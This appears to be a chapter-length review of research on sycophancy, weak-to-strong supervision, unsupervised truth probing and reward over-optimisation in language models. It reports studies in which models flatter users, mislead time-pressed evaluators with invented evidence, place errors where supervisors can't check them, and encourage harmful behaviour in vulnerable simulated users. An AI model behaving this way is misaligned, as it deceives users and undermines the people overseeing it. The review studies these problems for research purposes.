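Ren and colleagues mention an older trend on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit popular misconceptions. Scores at first fell as models grew, because larger models repeated the misconceptions more often, and then rose in even larger models. The initial drop is what one would expect if scale mainly helped models predict what people write. The later models also had more post-training, so size may not be the only reason scores recovered.

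### Mixed results in other models

Other comparisons from 2026 don't find a consistent effect of size. In *SyPS*, Huang, Fu and Ren (2026) gave nine open models the same personal situations in eight versions, for example with a user who was distressed or wanted reassurance, and measured how often each model's verdict changed between versions. The one model with 70 billion parameters changed its verdict least often, but models with 7 billion to 14 billion parameters differed widely from one another. Because the study included only one large model, that model's result could be due to its training rather than its size.

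*Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai, 2026) tested 13 models with 0.6 billion to 20 billion parameters on 4,950 prompts in which a user states an opinion and asks for agreement. The smallest model agreed every time and the largest agreed 39 per cent of the time, but OLMo 3, with 7 billion parameters, agreed only 12 per cent of the time. The paper mainly studied what happens when a model plays a character. In nine of the models, more agreeable characters agreed with users more, but the paper found no clear relation between this effect and size.

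Newer models may also resist one form of pressure without resisting pressure in general. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, asked 106 models about 20 personal decisions, such as which of two names to give a cat. Each model got a neutral question, "Is Luna the better choice?", and a leading one, "Luna is the better choice, right?" The leading version made GPT-3.5 Turbo agree 4 percentage points more often and GPT-6.1 Sol 28 points less often. Five of the six main model families changed in the same direction from older to newer releases.

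The resistance disappeared when the user expressed the same preference differently. "I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?" increased agreement by 24 points on average, and did so in 105 of the 106 models, including all those that resisted "right?" most strongly. Replacing "right?" with "maybe?" also increased agreement, by 27 points. A model that had learned to value independent judgment should respond to the user's preference in much the same way however it is worded. These models may instead have learned that agreeing with a leading question looks sycophantic. (Agreeing with someone who has already named the cat may also just be good manners, though half of the questions concerned weightier choices such as job offers.)

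Parikh's results compare model generations, not sizes. The generational trend also depends on the wording of the neutral question. When that question named both options, the average effect of "right?" nearly vanished.

### Balancing information and kindness

People don't always tell the plain truth to someone whose feelings are at stake. Asked about a friend's terrible cake, they may say that it was "not amazing". Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, used a mathematical model of such remarks to estimate what language models give weight to. It assumes that a speaker chooses words according to

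U = w<sub>inf</sub>U<sub>inf</sub> + w<sub>soc</sub>U<sub>soc</sub> + w<sub>pre</sub>U<sub>pre</sub>

The first term is how well the remark conveys the speaker's real opinion, the second is how good it makes the listener feel, and the third is how well it presents the speaker as having a certain balance of honesty and kindness. The number φ describes that balance, from 0 for pure kindness to 1 for pure information. The researchers gave models the speaker's real opinion as a star rating and eight possible remarks, then found the weights that best explained the models' choices.

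*Using Cognitive Models to Reveal Value Trade-offs in Language Models* (Murthy and Qian, 2025) separates wanting to help someone from wanting to look kind. The researchers expected a sycophantic speaker to care a lot about appearing kind, and little about informing people or making them feel good. Commercial models showed this pattern when the prompt told them to make someone feel good. By default they leaned towards information, and letting them reason a little raised φ by about 0.2. Prompts shifted the models' priorities more than similar instructions shift people's.

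Murthy and colleagues also tracked how models weighed truth against approval during eight training runs on models with 7 billion or 8 billion parameters. Most of the change came in the first quarter of training, and the choice of starting model mattered more than the feedback data or the training algorithm. Training on ratings thus seems to adjust a balance the model already has. But the starting models had already been instruction-tuned, so that balance might not come from predicting text. Because the study varied reasoning and training but not size, it can't show whether larger models put more weight on the truth.

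Some of its questions also ask what a particular speaker would most likely say, and a model could answer those just by predicting how tactful people would be.

### Resisting the user and predicting the rater

In all these experiments, the pressure comes from a user or from someone whose opinion the user reports. The rater is a different person, who sees the conversation during training and may know that the user is wrong. If so, someone who predicts the rater well would expect a polite correction to be rated higher than agreement. A user's false claim therefore creates a divergence case only when the rater shares the mistake.

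| What guides the model | The rater knows the user is wrong | The rater shares the user's mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Value concept | Correct the user | Correct the user |
| Rater-prediction concept | Correct the user | Agree with the user |
| Habit of agreeing with users | Agree with the user | Agree with the user |

Most tests of factual sycophancy belong in the middle column, because they use facts that a rater could know or look up. De Marez and colleagues found that larger instruction-tuned models resist sycophancy more, which is evidence against the idea that models agree more as they get larger. But it isn't evidence that they rely on human values rather than rater prediction, since improvement in either concept would have the same effect.

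It is also unclear what a model has learned when it gives in to a user's false claim. Hardly any rater would approve of the claim that 1 + 1 = 956446, so a model that accepts it is not predicting raters accurately. It has more likely learned a cruder rule, such as that raters usually approve of agreement. Sharma and colleagues found in preference data that people more often prefer answers that match a user's views, so training could easily teach that rule. A larger model might replace it with a more accurate idea of when raters want agreement. That model would pass more tests with checkable facts but still mislead users wherever raters can't tell that the user is wrong.

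Advice about personal life comes closer to the last column. A rater who reads only one person's account of a quarrel may accept it as readily as the person who wrote it. The software developer Simon Willison quotes a 2026 analysis by Anthropic of conversations in which people asked its model Claude for personal guidance. An automatic classifier found sycophantic behaviour in 9 per cent of them overall, but in 25 per cent of those about relationships and 38 per cent of those about spirituality. Claude may have been giving the kind of answers raters approve of, or it may have had no better evidence of the truth than they did, since it too has only one side of a quarrel and there may be no agreed answer to spiritual questions.

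## Experiments on which concept a model picks up when both fit

Comparing finished models can't show what a model learned from its ratings, because outsiders rarely know which mistakes the raters made. Some researchers get around this by choosing the mistakes themselves. They give a model examples that two concepts fit equally or almost equally well, then test it on cases where the concepts imply different answers. The best-known experiments use a small language model in place of the human rater. Others use a person's values and a matter of style as the two concepts, or search a network for a representation of truth without using labels.

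### Training a strong model on a weak model's labels

Burns and colleagues designed the weak-to-strong experiment to imitate people supervising a model that knows more than they do. They first trained a small base model on the true labels for a task. This model, the supervisor, then labelled new examples and made many mistakes. Next they trained a larger base model, the student, on the supervisor's labels alone. Finally, they trained another copy of the larger model on true labels to find its ceiling, the accuracy it could have reached with a perfect supervisor. They summarise the result as the performance gap recovered:

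PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

Suppose the supervisor answers 700 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions correctly, the student 800 and the ceiling model 900. The student has recovered 100 of the 200 answers that separate the supervisor from the ceiling model, or 50 per cent of the gap. A student that copied its supervisor exactly would also answer 700 correctly, and so would recover 0 per cent.

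The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest took about ten million times as much computation to train as the smallest. The tasks were 22 language benchmarks (some on ethics), chess puzzles, and predicting which ChatGPT answers human raters had preferred. Nearly all the students did better than their supervisors. On the language benchmarks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap with a GPT-2-level supervisor. Larger students recovered more of the gap on these benchmarks but less of it in chess. On the ChatGPT ratings, students usually recovered only about 10 per cent and almost never more than 20.

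In the ratings task, the "true" labels are the raters' own preferences. A student that closed the whole gap would therefore have become better at predicting those raters, including their blind spots, even though this task sounds closest to the question of whether models learn human values. The low figure means that a small model's guesses about human ratings were a poor way to teach a large model to predict them, not that the students failed to find the value concept.

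### Larger students copied fewer mistakes

To measure copying, Burns and colleagues checked how often each student gave the same answer as its supervisor. In the example above, suppose the student agrees with 660 of the supervisor's 700 right answers and 160 of its 300 wrong ones. Each question has only two possible answers, so the student is right on the 140 questions where it disagrees with a wrong answer, and it gets 660 + 140 = 800 right in total. It agrees with its supervisor 82 per cent of the time, whereas a student that was always right would agree only 70 per cent of the time. The real students often agreed with their supervisor much more often than the supervisor was right, so they were copying some of its mistakes.

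However, larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity to learn those mistakes and training rewarded them for doing so. Burns and colleagues suggest that smaller models' errors may be hard for larger models to fit, at least when training data is limited. This result is the most direct experimental evidence that scale can favour learning the intended concept over imitating whoever supplied the labels.

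Longer training weakened the effect. When the gap between student and supervisor was large, the student's accuracy on the ratings task often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data. Stopping each student at its peak accuracy would have raised the recovered share by about 5 percentage points on the ratings task and 15 on the language benchmarks, but finding that peak requires true labels. The two results are compatible if a large student starts with the concept it already has and learns the supervisor's errors later. Burns and colleagues expect that plain training on the supervisor's labels, with unlimited data, would produce a perfect imitation of the supervisor.

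The copying fell when the training included a term that rewards the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when these contradict the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this term raised the typical recovery on the language benchmarks from about 25 to nearly 80 per cent. The method works if the student's confident answer is right. If a model were most confident about what a rater would say, the term would push it further towards predicting the rater.

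Training on the weak supervisor's flawed labels also made the right answers more salient. Averaged over several language tasks, a linear probe trained on true labels was 72 per cent accurate on the original models and 78 per cent accurate on models that had been trained on the weak labels. Fine-tuning the whole model on true labels gave 82 per cent. The probe was also noticeably more accurate than the student's own answers, so the student's activations contained information about the right answers that was missing from its output. Burns and colleagues didn't report a matching probe for the supervisor's answers, which might have become more salient too.

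### Why human mistakes may be easier to copy

Burns and colleagues worry that future models will copy people's errors more easily than these students copied a small model's, a concern they call imitation saliency. Hardly any text describes which questions a GPT-2-level model gets wrong, so a student has to learn those errors from the labels. A model trained on human labels may already have a salient concept of how people judge, and could switch to it after very few examples.

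If so, the trend with size might reverse. A larger student isn't much better prepared to predict a small model's errors, but it predicts people's responses better on many tasks, though not on every task that depends on human quirks. So we can't assume, without testing, that larger students would also copy fewer errors from human raters.

A second difference also favours the students. Their training text probably included many correct human answers to questions like those in the tests, which makes the right concept easier to find than it would be for work that no person can do. Burns and colleagues tried to avoid this by using an older image classifier to supervise a model that had never seen category labels. The student still did much better than its supervisor, which suggests that the effect doesn't depend entirely on having read the answers. However, an image classifier's errors are no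 more like a person's than a small language model's are.

### When a student can't fit the mistakes cheaply

In *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) later explained why a student that trains on wrong labels doesn't simply learn them. They showed that the student can correct its teacher when it can't fit the teacher's mistakes without making additional errors elsewhere. Their example of a teacher is a crude rule that labels a film review positive if it contains "incredible" more often than "horrible", and negative if the reverse is true.

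A student that only counts words can learn this rule exactly, by giving weight to those two words and no others, but it then repeats every mistake the rule makes. A student that represents reviews by their meaning places a scathing review containing "incredible" close to many other scathing reviews that the rule labelled correctly, so it can't easily call that review positive without mislabelling the others too. In Lang and colleagues' experiment, the rule mislabelled 11 per cent of the negative reviews, while a student of this kind mislabelled at most 4 per cent in any of five runs. There was no such gain on the positive reviews, where the rule mislabelled 33 per cent and the student up to 35 per cent.

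In the company summary example, a model that represents only whether a summary is misleading would struggle to copy the rater's mistake about the warehouse, because similar summaries get low ratings when they mislead about figures in the main table. A model that also represents how hard each fact is to check can distinguish the footnote cases and copy the mistake without predicting other ratings less accurately.

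Another line of theory puts this into an inequality. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) gives its general form as

student's error ≤ teacher's error − (misfit − ε)

where misfit is how far the student's predictions differ from the teacher's labels, and ε is a remainder that is small under favourable conditions. If the teacher's error is 0.20, the misfit 0.08 and the remainder 0.01, the student's error is at most 0.13. A student strong enough to reproduce every label has a misfit of zero, so it keeps all of the teacher's errors. By this reasoning the benefit should disappear for a very strong student that trains for long enough on enough labels.

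Real training stops well short of that point, and its limits can filter out errors. Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, analysed a simple neural network with plenty of data and found that it corrected its teacher's labels early in training, but that further training could undo the improvement. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, also concluded that too much optimisation makes a student rely too heavily on the weak labels. The accuracy of Burns and colleagues' students also rose and then fell.

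Limiting the number of labels can also filter out a teacher's errors. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) studied linear models trained until they fit every label. Even a student no more powerful than its teacher could outperform it if the number of labels fell within a certain range. With too few labels, the student learns little about the task, and with too many, it has enough information to reconstruct the teacher, including its errors. The paper cites experiments by Busbridge and others with large language models, in which adding more of the teacher's labels eventually eliminated the student's advantage.

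Larger size sometimes helped the student in these models. When Zeinalpour and Najafi gave the student more features than its teacher, the outcome depended on whether labels or features were scarcer. If labels were scarcer, the student beat its teacher only within a limited range of label counts. If features were scarcer, the student could beat its teacher only above a certain size, and more labels then helped. A larger model could therefore fall into either case, depending on how much rating data its developers collect.

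The theory also implies that the most accurate supervisor isn't always the best one. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) proves this for supervisors whose errors a student can represent to different degrees. This happens because the student inherits the errors it can represent and may filter out the rest. Suppose a human rater is wrong in 10 per cent of cases, always because they missed a footnote, and a small model is wrong in 15 per cent, for reasons the student can't represent. The student might inherit most of the rater's errors but few of the small model's, and so learn more from the small model.

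### Later experiments with biased and human labels

Open models show the same basic effect. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) repeated the experiment on 15 of the original language tasks with 12 pairs of models. The supervisors had 1 billion to 3 billion parameters and the students 7 billion to 9 billion. The paper attributes the students' gains to complementary knowledge, meaning that supervisor and student each know things the other doesn't. For example, a student with 60 per cent accuracy can reach 75 per cent after training on a supervisor with 70 per cent accuracy. On this account, some of the gain comes from the supervisor teaching the student something new, so a high recovered share doesn't always mean that the student already had the right concept.

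Copying remains a problem in later work. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) found that strong students overfitted to wrong labels in mathematics, and that removing those labels tended to remove the hard questions too. Improving both the labels and the questions recovered the whole gap for some models. Such repairs are easier in mathematics than they would be for advice or summaries. *Trust Functions* (2026) notes that students in earlier studies consistently did worse than models trained on true labels, and that confidently wrong labels do the most damage when the new cases differ from the training data.

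In some cases the student model copied its supervisor's weaknesses as well as the behavior it was meant to learn. In *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*, Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-3.5 to talk like a pirate, using answers from a much weaker model, Falcon 7B. Asked who played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*, Falcon answered in a pirate's voice but wrongly named John Wayne instead of Paul Newman. After training on such answers, GPT-3.5 picked up the voice but also some of Falcon's incompetence. Asked for words that rhyme with "instruct", it promised to help but gave none, although it had listed rhymes easily before the training.

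Somerstep and colleagues avoided this by having GPT-3.5 rewrite the labels before using them as training data. They gave it a prompt containing several of Falcon's answers, followed by a new question. GPT-3.5 copied the style of the examples but used its own knowledge for the facts, so it named Paul Newman in a pirate's voice. The method depends on the model inferring the intended lesson from flawed examples. In this experiment, "a pirate who gets film trivia wrong" was apparently a less natural reading of the examples than the intended one. With human ratings, "what a hurried rater would prefer" might be at least as natural a reading as "what is better", and rewriting the labels would then preserve the raters' mistakes.

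Researchers have paid less attention to systematically biased teachers than to generally weak ones. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) studies teachers that have learned a misleading pattern, such as an association between the right answer and a demographic group. It proposes retraining the student on only the examples the student is most confident about. Like the confidence term Burns and colleagues used, this method assumes that the student's most confident judgments are its least biased.

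Tests with real human labellers are rarer still. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, asked five people to judge which of two blog posts a man had written. They were right 60 per cent of the time on the test questions and 54 per cent on the 48 examples later used in a prompt. A base model reached 80 per cent when given true labels and did much worse with the human ones. But the human labels in the prompt were close to random, so the model could learn little about the task from them. That is a different problem from labellers having a blind spot that the model could learn to predict.

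The same study used real labels comparing chatbot answers, and counted an answer as correct if a majority of four people had picked it. Training on single annotators' labels gave worse results than training on labels the model had produced itself. This could mean that the model was better than a single annotator at identifying the more helpful answer. It could equally mean that the model was good at predicting what most people would choose, since a majority of other people decided which answer was correct.

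### Mistakes where the supervisor is ignorant

A model that treated cases differently depending on whether its supervisor could judge them would be a bigger concern than one that copied errors. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) looked for this in *Super(ficial)-alignment* by training students to prefer harmless answers while giving them a conflicting goal, such as helpfulness. The conflicting goal made the students worse at preferring harmless answers. The researchers then measured the share of the resulting errors that fell in cases a strong model could judge confidently and the weak supervisor couldn't. For example, 40 such errors out of 100 would give a score of 0.4.

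Most scores were around 0.2 or higher, and some exceeded 0.5 with the weakest supervisor. They rose as the capability gap between student and supervisor widened. Part of the rise is automatic, because there are more cases where a stronger student has knowledge that its supervisor lacks. But the scores grew faster than the number of such cases, and Yang and colleagues conclude that stronger models are more prone to deceiving their supervisors.

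At least part of the results has a simpler explanation. On questions the supervisor can answer, its labels push the student strongly towards harmlessness. On other questions, its labels are uncertain or often wrong, so they do less to counter the second goal. Errors would then be concentrated on questions the supervisor can't answer, even if the student had no representation of the supervisor. Scores didn't improve when the researchers kept only confident, correct labels, which counts against this explanation. But this filtering also left the student with no labels for the uncertain cases, so training would still counter the second goal least in those cases.

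Yang and colleagues had to add the conflicting goal themselves. They saw a similar pattern when they compared students trained without a conflicting goal to models trained on true labels, but they acknowledge that the wrong labels alone could have produced it. Whatever the cause, the experiments suggest that a growing capability gap moves a model's errors to places where its supervisor won't notice them.

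### Values against surface features

In *Deep Value Benchmark*, Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested which of two concepts a model uses when both explain the same choices. They showed models a series of choices a user made between two AI assistants. In one series, the user always picks the assistant that avoids harm and writes formally over one that promotes justice and writes informally. The user could care about avoiding harm or just like formal language. The test question then swaps the styles, and the model has to predict whether this user would choose an informal assistant that avoids harm or a formal one that promotes justice.

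The values came from the philosopher W. D. Ross's list of moral duties and a widely used psychological theory of basic values. The researchers generated the surface features with a language model and kept 20 that people judged to be shallow, broadly applicable and neutral. Nine models answered about 12,000 questions each, after seeing 5, 20 or 40 of the user's choices. They predicted the choice that matched the value 30 per cent of the time, and each model did so less than half the time. Seeing more examples made no difference, which is expected because every example fit both explanations.

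The table shows the share of predictions that followed the value under the standard prompt. Google and OpenAI don't publish their models' sizes, but they sell them as smaller and larger versions.

| Family | Smaller versions | Largest version tested |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 37% (8 billion parameters) | 24% (70 billion) |
| GPT-4o | 27% (mini) | 25% |
| GPT-4.1 | 35% (nano), 23% (mini) | 24% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 34% (Flash-Lite) | 40% (Flash) |

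The smaller model followed the value more often in three of the five pairs that Ashkinaze and colleagues compared. The average difference within a pair was only 7 percentage points, and all the models are from 2024 and 2025, so the benchmark gives little support for a trend in either direction. But it is evidence against the idea that scale reliably moves models from surface features to values.

Telling the models to follow the underlying value raised the rate only to 33 per cent. Letting them reason first lowered it to 25 per cent, apparently because they often mentioned the surface features in their reasoning. The models did well when the researchers told them which values the choices expressed, so they seem to have struggled mainly to work out the value from the examples. They represented the values but picked up the style more readily.

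A surface feature differs from a rater's approval, however. A preference for formal language is a matter of taste and involves no mistake about which answer is better. The models were also predicting a person's choice whichever answer they gave, and a good concept of that person would include both their values and their tastes. The benchmark shows which explanation of someone's choices a model picks up more easily, but not whether a model trained on those choices would adopt the person's values or learn to predict their approval.

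The answer that follows the value isn't always the correct prediction. Someone who has chosen the formal assistant 40 times in a row may really love formality, and the examples don't rule that out. Ashkinaze and colleagues make a similar point and suggest that differences between models are more informative than the absolute rates. The people they asked to check the materials matched values to choices very accurately, but in those checks each value was still paired with its original style. Without human results on the swapped questions, it is hard to say how far 30 per cent is below a sensible rate.

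The experiment also used examples in a prompt rather than training. A few dozen choices may be too few for a model to pick up a subtle value that would be clear from thousands of ratings. But real ratings rarely confound a value with a surface feature this completely, so a model trained on them would see some cases where the two differ.

### Searching for truth without labels

If human labels contain mistakes, one solution is to do without them. In 2022, Collin Burns and others proposed a method called contrast-consistent search, which looks for a direction in a model's activations that behaves as truth should. It turns each question into two statements, one ending in "yes" and the other in "no", and trains a probe to give each a probability, p. The probe tries to minimise

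[p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + [the smaller of p(yes) and p(no)]²

The first term requires the two probabilities to add up to 1, since exactly one of the statements is true. The second discourages the probe from assigning 50 per cent to every statement. Training doesn't require anyone to know the right answers, so human labelling errors can't affect it.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions satisfies these conditions equally well. To illustrate this, they added "banana" or "shed" at random to the end of film reviews. Suppose a probe gives "yes" a probability of 1 and "no" a probability of 0 whenever the text contains "banana", and the reverse whenever it contains "shed". Both terms are then zero, though the probe has learned nothing about the film. In their experiment with Chinchilla,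 a 70-billion-parameter model, many of the probes did this, and two other unsupervised methods also separated the reviews by the added word.

A more realistic version added a person's opinion. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert whose answers everybody copies, then gave her a randomly chosen opinion on whether the review was positive or negative. The methods accurately recovered Alice's opinion but mostly missed the review's actual sentiment. A visualisation of the activations showed that the model represented both, with Alice's opinion more prominent. With an instruction-tuned model, the prompt had to repeat Alice's view several times before the result was as clear.

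The probe may have picked up a rater-prediction concept instead of the truth, or, as Farquhar and colleagues point out, it might only detect whether the word in Alice's opinion matches the word at the end of the statement. In a further experiment that avoids this problem, Alice sorted texts by topic correctly except when they were about companies, where she gave wrong answers because she disliked capitalism. Almost half the probes, which differed only in their random starting values, predicted Alice's wrong answer on new texts about companies, for which the prompt gave no opinion. The other two methods usually still found the right topic, so an opinion that the model had to infer was less salient than one stated outright.

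A rater's verdict is more like an opinion the model has to infer than one stated in the prompt, because ratings come after the answer. Farquhar and colleagues expect the problem to persist as methods improve, since a model also represents what many different people believe, and those beliefs are usually consistent too. They therefore reject Burns's hope that only a few things inside a model resemble truth.

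Internal Coherence Maximization, the method that Alizadeh and colleagues applied to moral judgments, also depends on the right concept already being salient. Wen and colleagues, who developed the method, showed this by inventing a person who prefers poems that mention the sun. The method did no better than chance, because the sun is not part of the model's concept of a good poem. When the concept was salient, the method often matched training on true labels. On a test of common misconceptions, it did somewhat worse than training on true labels with an 8-billion-parameter model but about as well with a 70-billion-parameter model. The right answers may therefore become more salient as models grow, when no stronger concept competes with them.

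Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, added such competitors. They tested methods for getting Llama 3.1 8B to tell right from wrong solutions to maths problems, after marking one solution in each pair at random. When the mark was a character who agreed with the solution, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Arbitrary features of the text had much less effect, with extra punctuation usually lowering accuracy by less than 5 points and a change of tense by less than 2. In another test, with statements by politicians and other public figures, nearly all the methods sorted the statements by political leaning even when prompted to judge which were factually correct.

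Canavan and colleagues also mixed maths solutions with political opinions that have no correct answer, and found that the methods' confidence was roughly as high on the opinions as on the maths. This weakens the case for using confidence on questions beyond human knowledge to identify which representation is the truth.

They tested the effect of distracting features at only one model size, so it is unknown whether a person's opinion becomes more or less distracting as models grow. Another of their tests compared two sizes. They trained a probe on simple labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger, then used it to tell safe computer commands from malicious ones. Given one safe and one malicious command, the probe ranked them correctly 67 per cent of the time in the 8-billion-parameter Llama and 87 per cent in the 70-billion-parameter version. A few easy labels that people can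 get right may therefore generalise better in a larger model, though the commands included no opinion for the probe to pick up instead.

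## What happens when models are trained against raters who can be fooled

Most of the experiments on competing concepts used fixed sets of labelled examples. In reinforcement learning, the model writes the answers that get scored, so a scoring mistake that is rare at first can come to affect many answers. Researchers have studied this problem with artificial raters and with real people, and at least one company has encountered it accidentally in a product. Few of these cases involved models of different sizes.

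### Over-optimising a reward model

Over-optimisation happens when training keeps raising a reward model's score while the quality that the score is supposed to measure gets worse. Measuring this with people would have taken far too many ratings, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human raters with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate it. They then optimised a language model against each imitation and scored the results with the gold model.

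One way to optimise is to have the language model write n answers and keep the one with the highest score. The gold score then followed

R = d(α − βd)

where d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's usual ones. (It is the square root of a quantity called the KL divergence, and grows slowly with n.) The constant α is how fast quality improves at first, and β is how fast the reward model's mistakes undo the improvement. With invented values of 1 for α and 0.25 for β, quality peaks at R = 1 when d = 2, which takes about 150 answers per question. By d = 4 the whole gain is gone. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall, with log d in place of the second d.

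Larger reward models withstood optimisation better because β shrank steadily as they grew. In the example, lowering β to 0.20 would raise the peak to 1.25 and delay it until about 1,400 answers per question. The size of the language model mattered much less. Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger model started with better answers and gained less from optimisation, but both had nearly the same peak distance and gap between the reward model's score and the gold score, so the larger model showed no sign of exploiting the reward model more. Two sizes from the GPT-3 era are limited evidence, and the researchers warn that their trends may not hold once models can actively manipulate a reward model.

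The gold model played the rater in this experiment and gave the over-optimised answers lower scores, so the language model had not learned to please its rater. It had learned to exploit mistakes that the reward model made and the rater did not. A larger reward model makes fewer of these mistakes because it imitates the rater more closely, but for the same reason it would presumably copy more of the rater's own mistakes. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment leaves out any mismatch between the ratings and what people want. A larger reward model might therefore stop rewarding nonsense but still reward answers that fool the rater, such as the summary that leaves out the warehouse.

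Later work has clarified the role of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and reward models with 0.6 billion to 4 billion. They found that the achievable gain in quality grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the KL divergence, or d². The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. If developers let a model move further than the comparisons can support, they gain nothing and risk over-optimisation. More data also helps only slowly, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log M by just 40 per cent.

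The pattern held when Aouad and colleagues added random noise that changed a third of the labels, but this didn't test errors that raters share. Extra comparisons average out random errors, whereas they make a reward model learn shared errors more thoroughly. The study used a single language model throughout, so its results don't show whether larger models exploit reward models differently.

### Sudden changes as agents grow

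*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) varied model size by a factor of 100 to 10,000, but it studied agents in simulators and a video game rather than language models. The agents were trained on nine flawed reward formulas for tasks such as directing traffic, setting pandemic restrictions and dosing insulin. More capable agents did worse on the true objective under five of the formulas, and the drop was sudden under four of those five.

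In one traffic task, the true aim was short journeys, but the reward was based on average speed. Small networks merged a self-driving car onto the motorway, which slowed the other cars a little. Networks above a certain size stopped the car on the slip road instead. The many cars already on the motorway no longer had to brake, so average speed rose even though the stopped car's passengers made no progress. Tests of only the smaller networks would have given no warning of this behaviour.

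Increasing model size wasn't always harmful. In the video game, larger networks rewarded for surviving while shooting as little as possible flew more skilfully and scored more points on the true measure.

The sudden drops fit Marks's argument that trickery could appear abruptly once a model can do it well. But these agents started training with no concept of a good commute, whereas a language model already has some concept of a good summary when the ratings begin. The agents also optimised an exact formula, which is a much steadier target than a person's opinion.

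### Convincing people without being right

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested real people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained one model with 7 billion parameters to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. For question answering, they used two reward models, one trained on judgments of this task and the other on general chatbot preferences. They rewarded the programming model when its programs passed the two simplest tests available, because a pilot study showed that people check programs with a few simple tests.

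Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program. Training made these evaluators more likely to approve the models' work but barely changed how often that work was correct.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Judgments that were mistaken | Wrong answers that people accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
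| Passages, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The trained models defended wrong answers more consistently and backed them with invented or selectively quoted evidence that people found more believable. Their programs became harder to read, and wrong ones could pass every test an evaluator wrote, even though those tests were not used in training. Passing them could mean that the model was predicting the rater, but a program that passes two simple tests will often pass a third whether or not the model represents the person who wrote the test.

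In a post for ICLR Blogposts, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll point out serious problems with the passage experiments. The training code cut the passages from about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) to 482. GPT-4o judged that 86 to 88 per cent of the questions couldn't be answered from the remaining text. The reward model received none of the passage. Since the language model usually lacked the text needed to find the right answer, and the reward model had no text to check answers against, training could improve little except how convincing the arguments sounded.

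Chandna and colleagues repeated the experiment for the general reward model. They gave both models the full passage, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and had it reason before answering. Training now raised accuracy from 49 to 72 per cent. When they truncated the passage again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. They tested only this setting of the three and did not repeat the human study. Truncation was milder in the programming experiment, where about a third of the problem descriptions were cut short.

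The original researchers replied that they had meant the reward model to lack the passage, because people short of time can't check long texts either. That is true of many raters, but it doesn't justify hiding most of the passage from the language model, which left it with no accurate value concept for training to build on. The passage results show that a model trained this way can mislead people, but not that training favors rater prediction when the model has the correct information. In the corrected version, preferences collected from ordinary chatbot users were good enough for training to reward correct answers. Both the original study and the new test used one model size per task.

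### Different behaviour for different judges

A model that predicts its judge should behave differently when the judge changes. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, found this in a simulation. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they were tempted to do something harmful, such as abuse drugs. Most rewarded sound advice, but a minority rewarded encouragement to do it.

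Even when that minority was only 2 per cent of users, the model learned to encourage them and still gave everyone else sensible advice. It could recognise the minority from background details, which usually implied that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The effect persisted when the details didn't mention gullibility.

A value concept can't easily explain this, since drug abuse is no better for a trusting person than for an independent one. But the model may have learned only a crude rule, such as encouraging users whose descriptions contain certain cues, without representing anyone's approval. Either way, the result weakens the hope that rare divergence cases won't affect training. Such cases also made up 2 per cent of comparisons in the company summary example, where a model could recognise them by the footnote.

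Paid raters are harder to target because a model usually knows nothing about the particular person who will judge its answer. Williams and colleagues note that it can therefore exploit only weaknesses that are common among raters. The harmful behaviour also appeared in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, but the researchers tuned the training of those models less, so the results can't show whether larger models target users more.

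### What preference data reward

Ordinary ratings may contain enough bias to cause such problems. Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's preference data on 23 features, then used the labels to predict which answer the rater had chosen. Matching the user's views was one of the best predictors.

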